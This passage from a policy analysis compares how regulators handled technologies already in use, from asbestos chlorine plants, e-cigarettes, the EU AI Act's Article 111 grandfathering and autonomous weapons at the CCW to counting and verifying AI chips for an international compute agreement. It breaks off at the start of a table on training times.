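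By then, American asbestos use had fallen from a peak of about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year. Workplace rules, better substitutes and lawsuits by sick workers had done most of what the 1989 ban was meant to do. The largest remaining users were eight plants that made chlorine, which water companies need for disinfection. These plants pass electricity through salt water and use an asbestos diaphragm to keep the products apart. *EPA Finalizes Asbestos Ban* (2024), from ASDWA, the association of state drinking-water officials, reports that the EPA expected six of the eight to convert from asbestos before the other two.

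The agency stopped imports for chlorine plants almost at once but gave the plants years to use up the asbestos they had. eCFR's *Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024), the official online text of the rule, sets out these dates:

| Use | Companies may continue until |
|---|---|
| Vehicle brakes, oilfield brakes and most small gaskets | November 2024 |
| Sheet gaskets (flat seals) in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
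| Chlorine plants, and gaskets for making titanium dioxide | May 2029 |
| Up to two chlorine plants, if the owner is converting several | May 2032 |
| One last chlorine plant, if the owner is converting more than two | May 2036 |
| Gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site | December 2037 |

Asbestos gaskets and brakes that were already installed on the relevant date can stay. Nobody may legally replace them with new asbestos ones, so the exemption shrinks as individual parts wear out. The EPA also limited how much asbestos workers at the chlorine plants may breathe in the meantime. Owners who want the longest extensions must show that they converted their other plants on time, which gives them a reason to keep converting.

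The rule is still in force. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration set out to reconsider it in 2025 but dropped the idea that July. Chemical companies' associations had sued to weaken the rule, while a union and several health groups had sued to strengthen it. On 19 November 2026, the same appeals court that had struck down the first ban dismissed all the challenges. The court's opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026), holds that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The judges did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

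A better-prepared challenger might do well in another case. In September the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. The agency was also falling further behind its statutory deadlines and facing possible budget cuts, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

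Regulation of asbestos in new products was mostly delayed. The first ban would have ended nearly all sales by 1997, and the second allows some use until 2037. The delay harmed workers, who went on breathing the fibres, and some of them will fall ill decades from now. Neither ban covered asbestos already in walls and ceilings. Gelman describes it as still unregulated, although other American rules govern how workers remove it.

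### E-cigarettes

American regulators had a much stronger law for e-cigarettes than for chemicals. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, anyone who wants to sell a new tobacco product must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that allowing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The act puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as critics of the chemicals law had wanted that law to do.

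Congress grandfathered products that were on sale on 15 February 2007. Most existing cigarette brands could therefore stay on the market without an application, but almost no e-cigarettes qualified. This was an odd result, because e-cigarettes faced stricter requirements even though they are probably much less harmful than cigarettes.

In practice, companies could sell e-cigarettes for years without applying for permission. The 2009 law did not automatically cover e-cigarettes, and the FDA did not extend it to them until 2016, when several million Americans were already using them. The agency then relied on *enforcement discretion*, a regulator's choice not to act against some rule-breakers. Companies with products on sale in August 2016 could keep selling them while they prepared applications. The applications were first due in 2018, but in 2017 the agency moved the deadline to 2022.

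Juul, a small device with a strong dose of nicotine, took over the market in that period. The share of American high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 12% in 2017 to 28% in 2019. A group of paediatricians and health charities sued, and a federal judge ruled that the FDA had no authority to suspend the law for so long. The agency warned the court that suddenly clearing the market could send adult users back to cigarettes. The argument was serious, but each year of the FDA's delay had made it stronger. The judge ordered manufacturers to apply within ten months, and the pandemic pushed the deadline back to 9 September 2020.

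Companies applied for more than 6.5 million products by that date. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of them, since each combination of flavour, strength and bottle size needed its own application. The total later reached nearly 27 million. The FDA rejected almost all of them, mostly because the applicants had sent too little evidence. In April 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the agency in a dispute over how it had rejected flavoured products. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all of them tobacco- or menthol-flavoured. The last five were from Juul, which had stayed on sale for most of a decade without authorisation.

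The courts and the statute gave the FDA most of the legal authority it needed, but it could not control what shops sold. In January 2020 it had announced that it would act first against flavoured cartridges like Juul's, and had given disposable e-cigarettes lower priority. Among high-school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2% in 2019 to 27% in 2020. The Associated Press found in 2023 that shops were selling more than 5,800 disposable products, up from 365 in early 2020. Most came from China, and most of their makers had no authorisation. Altria, a cigarette company that owns an authorised e-cigarette brand, estimated in 2025 that illicit flavoured disposables made up more than 60% of the American market. Altria has an interest in a high figure, but nobody seriously disputes that the illegal market is large. In one operation in Chicago that year, officials seized 4.7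 million illegal e-cigarettes.

This has partly failed to control what is on sale. The established companies applied and then obeyed or sued, while importers with little to lose ignored the rule. Teenage use did fall steeply, to 8% of high-school students in 2024. The FDA's enforcement may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because Congress had also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 and the pandemic had kept teenagers apart.

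Earlier action would have faced a smaller market, with fewer dependent users and fewer shops that relied on selling to them. It would not have kept out every illegal product, since disposables arrived mainly after the 2016 rule. An AI rule could have the same problem if the large developers complied but customers turned to models from companies the regulator could not reach.

### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

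Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses AI systems and models that were on the market before its rules applied. Most of the Act's requirements concern "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to control a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and pass a *conformity assessment*, a check before sale that the system meets the requirements.

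The European Union changed many of the dates in July 2026 with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current version, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, comes to this:

| Already on the market | Before | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| AI in certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if part of a regulated product | None, unless the design changes significantly |
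| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark the output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The first paragraph of the article covers databases that EU governments share for border control, visas, asylum and policing. The people recorded in them often have little power to complain, yet the governments gave their own systems one of the latest deadlines in the act. Until that deadline, officials need only take the act's requirements into account when they evaluate each database.

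The second paragraph, on high-risk systems, contains the only open-ended exemption. A private company can keep using an old hiring system indefinitely. If the provider intended the system for public authorities, the provider and the authority using it must comply by August 2030, whether or not anyone has changed it.

The third paragraph covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under European Commission guidelines, they need not retrain an old model to make up for past omissions that they can no longer correct. The deadline therefore applies mainly to paperwork and continuing safety duties, and does not require providers to withdraw their models.

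The Omnibus added the fourth paragraph, on marking AI-generated content. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the Commission proposed a grace period of six months, the European Parliament proposed three, and they settled on four. That period ended on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to tell how many providers complied.

None of these paragraphs exempts existing systems from the bans in Article 5, which cover practices such as certain kinds of social scoring. In July 2026 the EU extended the bans to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December and also apply to systems that were already on the market. Lawmakers exempted existing systems from duties they considered costly but not urgent, and made no exemption where they thought the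 harm intolerable.

The Omnibus also made more systems eligible for the exemption. In the original text, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, high-risk systems had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to qualify. The new dates are 16 months later for stand-alone systems and two years later for those in regulated products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the official explanation of the changes, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. That is a fair reason to delay a duty that companies do not yet know how to meet, but any high-risk system that providers release during the delay can also become permanently exempt.

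### What counts as a significant change

A system loses its exemption if the provider significantly changes its design after the cut-off date. The act's original recitals equate such a change with a "substantial modification". The act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

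This definition fits old systems badly because most never had a conformity assessment under the act, so there is no approved plan to compare a change with. Some cases are still easy to classify. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not count, while adapting a system that ranks job applicants so that it also decides which employees to dismiss almost certainly would. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool with a newer one is harder, because the tool's purpose would be the same but its accuracy and biases might be quite different. Regulators and courts will probably have to settle such cases.

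The provider's incentive is similar to that of the power-station owner who put off improvements. If switching to a better model would trigger the full set of duties, some providers will keep the old one. This matters more for tools that do a routine job adequately, which buyers may keep for ten years, than for AI products that customers expect to improve every few months. A provider that stopped updating that kind of product in 2027 would soon lose business.

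### Two identical systems sold a month apart

The EU's high-risk rules for hiring software start to apply on 2 December 2027. Suppose two companies have each built software that ranks job applications, and the two programs work identically. Company A makes its first sale in the EU on 15 November 2027, and Company B on 15 December.

1. Company A's system is exempt. Company B must meet every requirement, including the conformity assessment, before it can sell a single copy.
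2. Company A can also sell new copies of the same system in 2029 or 2035 without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The recitals explain that the date that matters is when the first unit of that "type and model" went on the market.
3. If Company A sells one copy on 15 November and another on 15 December, both are therefore exempt. Identical systems sold a month apart get different treatment only if they count as different models.
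4. If Company A significantly changes the design in 2029, it must comply in full from then on.
5. If Company A intended the system for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it has changed nothing.

If compliance costs €300,000 and each company expects 100 customers, Company B has to recover an extra €3,000 from each customer for the same software. Job applicants get the act's protections only from Company B's system, though data-protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply to both.

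The second point makes this exemption more generous than the American one for asbestos parts. A gasket in place on the cut-off date can stay until it wears out, so the number of exempt gaskets can only fall. Company A's exemption covers the design, so the number of exempt copies can rise for years after the rules begin. This also gives providers a reason to sell at least one copy before the deadline. It is less clear how the rule applies to a hosted system, because its provider may run a single copy for all its customers and update it every week.

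The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so for now this is a case of delay, and nobody can say whether the rules have worked. But the other paragraphs of Article 111 show that the EU could set deadlines for existing systems when it wanted to, including for models that millions of people were already using. The open-ended exemption for private high-risk systems was a political choice, and lawmakers could replace it with a deadline.

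Negotiators of an international limit on AI hardware would face the same choice. If they exempted individual chips, the exempt stock would shrink as those chips failed or became obsolete, but if they exempted chip designs or companies, the exempt stock could keep growing.

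## Autonomous weapons already in service

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military purposes. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for one kind of military AI, the *autonomous weapon*, which is roughly a weapon that can find and attack a target without a person choosing that target. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Armed forces had used autonomous weapons for decades before the talks began, and did not intend to give them all up.

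### Weapons that pick their own targets

The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. A missile flying just above the sea may appear on a ship's radar less than a minute before it hits, so the crew can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without further orders. The Patriot air-defence system has a similar mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

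A treaty banning every weapon that can choose a target would ban both systems. Hardly any navy would accept that, because a sailor who had to approve each shot might be too late to save the ship. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons, but exempts crew-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they fire at objects, not people.

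Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they find a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, homes in on enemy radars. Its operators choose the area and the type of target but not the individual radar, so it is debatable whether a person selected the target. American officials have made a similar point about a missile that can recognise tanks. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous if a soldier fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if the soldier sends it to circle until it finds one.

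Pilots in Ukraine usually steer cheap attack drones by video, but jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Engineers therefore added a small computer that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already marked. In 2025 the supplier Auterion announced it would send Ukraine 33,000 of these kits. Most definitions of autonomous weapons would exclude such drones because the pilot still chooses the target. But the software can already recognise a vehicle, and letting it search for one would be a fairly small change. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets on its own. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have used such drones in a few cases but not yet widely.

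A definition of autonomous weapons can also exclude dangerous systems. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, points out that software that only recommends targets may not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person still gives the order, but it could greatly increase civilian deaths.

### The definition agreed in September 2026

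From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition was provisional, and the draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

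Two clauses of the draft dealt with weapons that states had already built. Under one, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The other called for a legal review of "any further development of, or modifications to, existing LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) if the change significantly affected how they chose and attacked targets. This resembles the AI Act's rule on significant changes, except that unmodified weapons were not exempt, because the draft's bans on unlawful use applied to old and new weapons alike.

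Neither clause seems to have survived. On 3 September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph closely matching the clause on stockpiles. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria regretted the loss of its language on manufacturing. A week later the United States and France both listed the review of modified weapons among the unresolved subjects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

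Delegates also argued over an exception for weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" chosen by a person. Ireland called this a loophole, because the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original judgement about the targets becomes. According to another United Nations transcript, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have chosen each target.

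The chair kept his wording but put an interpretation on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the exception covers a grouping that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation, but not a category within which the weapon makes its own choice. He added that the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its purpose.

On that reading, the definition includes several weapons that have been in service for decades. This does not make them illegal, since the group proposed to ban only weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war. Two other proposals would draw the line elsewhere. The ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. China's position paper of 2018 listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody could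 stop it once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. The proposals would probably apply as follows:

| Weapon | September 2026 definition | ICRC's ban on targeting people | China's 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Included | Not banned | Not included |
| Harpy hunting for radars | Included | Not banned | Not included |
| Drone that can only follow a target its pilot marked | Not included | Not banned | Not included |
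| Drone that searches for soldiers by itself | Included | Banned | Not included, unless it also learns and cannot be stopped |

China's definition leaves out every weapon known to be in service, including the ones that worry treaty supporters most. The ICRC's proposal would let navies keep their missile defences while banning drones that autonomously target people. It would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, so that a weapon could not classify a lorry or a bridge as having become a military target. Existing ship defences therefore rule out the simplest ban, but they do not prevent a useful one.

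### What each side wanted

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm to civilians. It wanted each state to decide how people should control them. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. It praised the definition, then asked for several more years of technical work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, the two countries had forced the group to drop a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a next step everyone could accept.

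Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Midway through the Review Conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC thought the September elements were a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027.

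The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of talks. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had begun the week with majority support. By 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, it had become a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

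The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would view it less favorably.

The outcome is weak evidence that deployment has ruled out a treaty. In their September statements, Russia and the United States did not argue that there were already too many autonomous weapons to regulate. Russia wanted to keep the advantages it expected from them. Their use in war may well have strengthened that motive, but Russia opposed a treaty before AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine.

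### A setting that can change after inspection

Even if governments agreed on a definition, they would have trouble checking compliance. Suppose a treaty allowed drones that follow a target marked by a pilot but banned drones that search for targets themselves. An inspector could examine a drone's camera and processor, read its software and confirm that it waited for the pilot to mark a target. The next day, its owner could load software that did not wait, without changing the drone's appearance or weight. The Phalanx poses a simpler version of the problem, since its crew can switch modes without changing the software.

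Flight tests would reveal much less about a drone's targeting software than they did about multiple-warhead missiles, because an army can test the software in a simulator or over a field. The army also has a legitimate reason to update the software often, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming.

One answer would be a rule like "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", which would count every drone with the necessary hardware as autonomous. The chair's emphasis on capability comes close to this. But the rule would greatly overcount, as it would have for cruise missiles at sea, because a processor that can follow a marked vehicle can often run software that searches for one. Ukraine makes drones by the million, so a limit based on hardware would either ban most of its guided drones or be too high to restrict much.

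Examining a wrecked or captured drone may show what its software could do, but not always whether a pilot chose the target on its last flight. Ukrainian specialists who took apart a V2U drone found a commercial Nvidia computing module inside. A treaty could require drones to keep tamper-resistant records of the operator's commands. Investigators could then check a suspicious strike if the drone's owner handed over the record or they recovered it themselves.

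The December draft provided for no inspections. It relied on states to review the legality of their own weapons and exchange practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, said in September that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An inspector would need at least the source code or the working software to tell a permitted drone from a banned one.

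### Why some technologies are harder to limit

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain this kind of obstacle with two variables in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation, and high integration means they will see more unrelated secrets when they do. Either condition is manageable alone. Satellites may be enough to monitor a widespread technology whose military form is obvious. If the military form is hard to recognise but exists at only a few isolated sites, a state can open those sites without revealing much else. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be rarest where both conditions hold, because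 any inspection thorough enough to work would reveal too much.

To test this, they classified modern weapons technologies on both variables and compared the results with the record of arms control. They conclude that the pattern broadly fits, but the evidence is limited. The classifications are qualitative judgements, and researchers' knowledge of which treaties succeeded may influence them. There are also too few major agreements to cleanly separate the effects of the two variables from those of other factors, such as how useful a weapon is or how badly two governments get on.

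The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 only partly fits the theory. Biological research is widespread and its military uses are hard to recognise, yet states agreed to a complete ban. They did so by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme. The theory therefore seems better at explaining why states cannot verify an agreement than why they cannot sign one.

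Attack drones fit the difficult combination well, because they use the same cameras, motors and processors as drones that film weddings or spray crops, and armies now use them in almost every kind of unit. But the theory mainly concerns the line between civilian and military uses, while the CCW talks are largely about two military uses of the same weapon. A Phalanx, for example, is plainly a gun, so the theory could explain why verification is hard in that case only if distinguishability covered the gun's mode as well as its purpose.

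Both variables, distinguishability and integration, can change. SALT II made some bombers easier to distinguish by requiring visible differences, and a drone treaty could perhaps require a separate, sealed component for target selection. Integration is harder to reverse, and each additional unit that relies on AI-guided drones gives an army more to hide from inspectors.

### Blinding lasers

Treaty supporters often cite the success of the protocol that CCW members adopted in October 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC (2026) argues that the ban worked because states acted before the weapons were in widespread use, and that autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" once armies have deployed them widely.

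The timing did help, because governments gave up very little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers when few soldiers had trained with them and no army depended on them. A Chinese company was already advertising one in 1995, and the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, which it cancelled that autumn.

But blinding lasers were also not very useful. They needed a clear line of sight, smoke or goggles could weaken them, and armies already had rifles to stop enemy soldiers. American commanders had reason to fear that cheap copies would blind their own pilots. The prospect of large numbers of permanently blinded veterans also made the weapon unusually repugnant.

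Two other bans suggest that a weapon's usefulness matters more than the timing of the ban. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when doing so was barely practical. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and Russia declined to renew the ban. By contrast, states had produced tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons before agreeing on a complete ban in 1993, by which time most major armies thought they could do without them. States had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023. Governments give up less when they ban a weapon early, but the ban probably will not last if the weapon later turns out to be valuable.

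The laser protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not their development or possession. Its negotiators defined the banned weapon by its purpose, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. This let armies keep the laser rangefinders and target markers they already had, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

Some delegations wanted a similar test for autonomous weapons in 2026. Ireland objected that the words "designed to" would create another loophole, and the group did not adopt a definition based on purpose. A laser built to blind people is a recognisable product with few other uses, but a drone designed to wait for its pilot can later operate without waiting. Its manufacturer could still truthfully say it had designed the drone for the permitted use.

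## The AI chips already installed

An inspector who takes apart a drone or an AI chip cannot tell what software it will run later. Most proposals for limiting AI still start by counting chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and very few companies can make them. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Three firms make the fast memory that the chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

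*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on governments to count data centres instead of chips. Developers are learning to split a training run among many sites, and a secret site may be hard to find, whereas nearly every advanced chip passes through the same few factories.

### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of a hardware agreement into three tasks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) Inspectors have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory to a monitored site, and check how owners use the chips at those sites. If tracking works from the first day, the search for existing chips has to succeed only once, because nobody can add to a hidden stock afterwards.

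Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared buildings to fail before monitoring or tracking does as the permitted amount of computing falls, because smaller buildings are harder to recognise and more numerous. Monitoring covers chips whose location inspectors already know, and someone can cut the power if every other method fails. Tracking covers a handful of factories, which governments could close as a last resort.

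They are a little too confident about tracking and monitoring, since closing the world's AI chip factories would be an extreme step. They also consider only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. But their ranking seems right, and it exposes a gap in existing plans. Of the eight proposals they compared, four set numerical limits on computing, and two of those include no measures for finding hidden chips.

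### How many chips there are

Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's total of 20 million in that unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the TPUv7, one of Google's newer chips, as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second.

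That leaves 4.5 million. Epoch attributed 1.1 million of these to China without naming the companies, and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is also their rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

These estimates can be off by a million H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about that amount, or 5%. A government could get a more accurate count by demanding sales ledgers, although the American plutonium accounts show that even an owner's records can be wrong.

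The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that rate has held, the total in December 2026 is probably between 40 and 50 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter.

Most of this hardware is not hard to find. Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. By September 2026 it had used satellite images, building permits and similar sources to map 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. The list has since grown to 99 sites. The largest by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers were also able to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at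 roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Ownership is concentrated as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their chips from cloud companies. The company that owns the chips often does not control the training, so an inspector would have to deal with renters as well as owners.

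### Smuggled chips

Sales records also stop being useful once a buyer resells the hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

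Nobody knows how many chips this involves. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 540 H100s at the $25,000 price Epoch AI assumes. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Epoch AI's own estimate is somewhat higher than earlier ones, though the ranges overlap.

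The same C4ADS study examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than 300 times the value of those 50 shipments. C4ADS found that the company's ownership was opaque and possibly tied to China. This illustrates how little an inspector would learn from a seller's records if they ended with an intermediary, though it is not evidence that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

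Some Chinese developers do not need to move chips to use them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally permit such rentals. A chip register could correctly place the hardware in Malaysia and still not show who was training which models on it.

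Smuggling would also complicate a baseline declaration. China would have to list hardware that its companies had obtained in violation of American law, and might leave it out unless the United States first promised not to punish anyone for it. An amnesty would be unpopular in Congress, but probably easier than searching for the chips.

### How small a hidden site can be

Satellites recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

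| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable site at about 10,000 chips. Their main evidence comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study cannot establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

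Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Even large loads can be ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The US government has identified 137 of these mines.

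All this assumes the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. More efficient chips make the problem slightly worse, because satellites detect the cooling, and these chips need less of it for the same amount of computing. Colossus 2 has about 0.84 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, so a similar site could fit nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents into 10 megawatts.

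### What a hidden cluster could train

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Most proposals set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A training run's total is the number of operations its chips perform from start to finish.

The strictest of the main proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this with three others from 2025, which are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future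 Human* by Anthony Aguirre:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Other hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
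| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Theirs is below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would let people keep using such models but forbid training new ones at that scale.

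An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in a real training run, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen of them would manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second, so they would need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. The same arithmetic gives these times for larger clusters:

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
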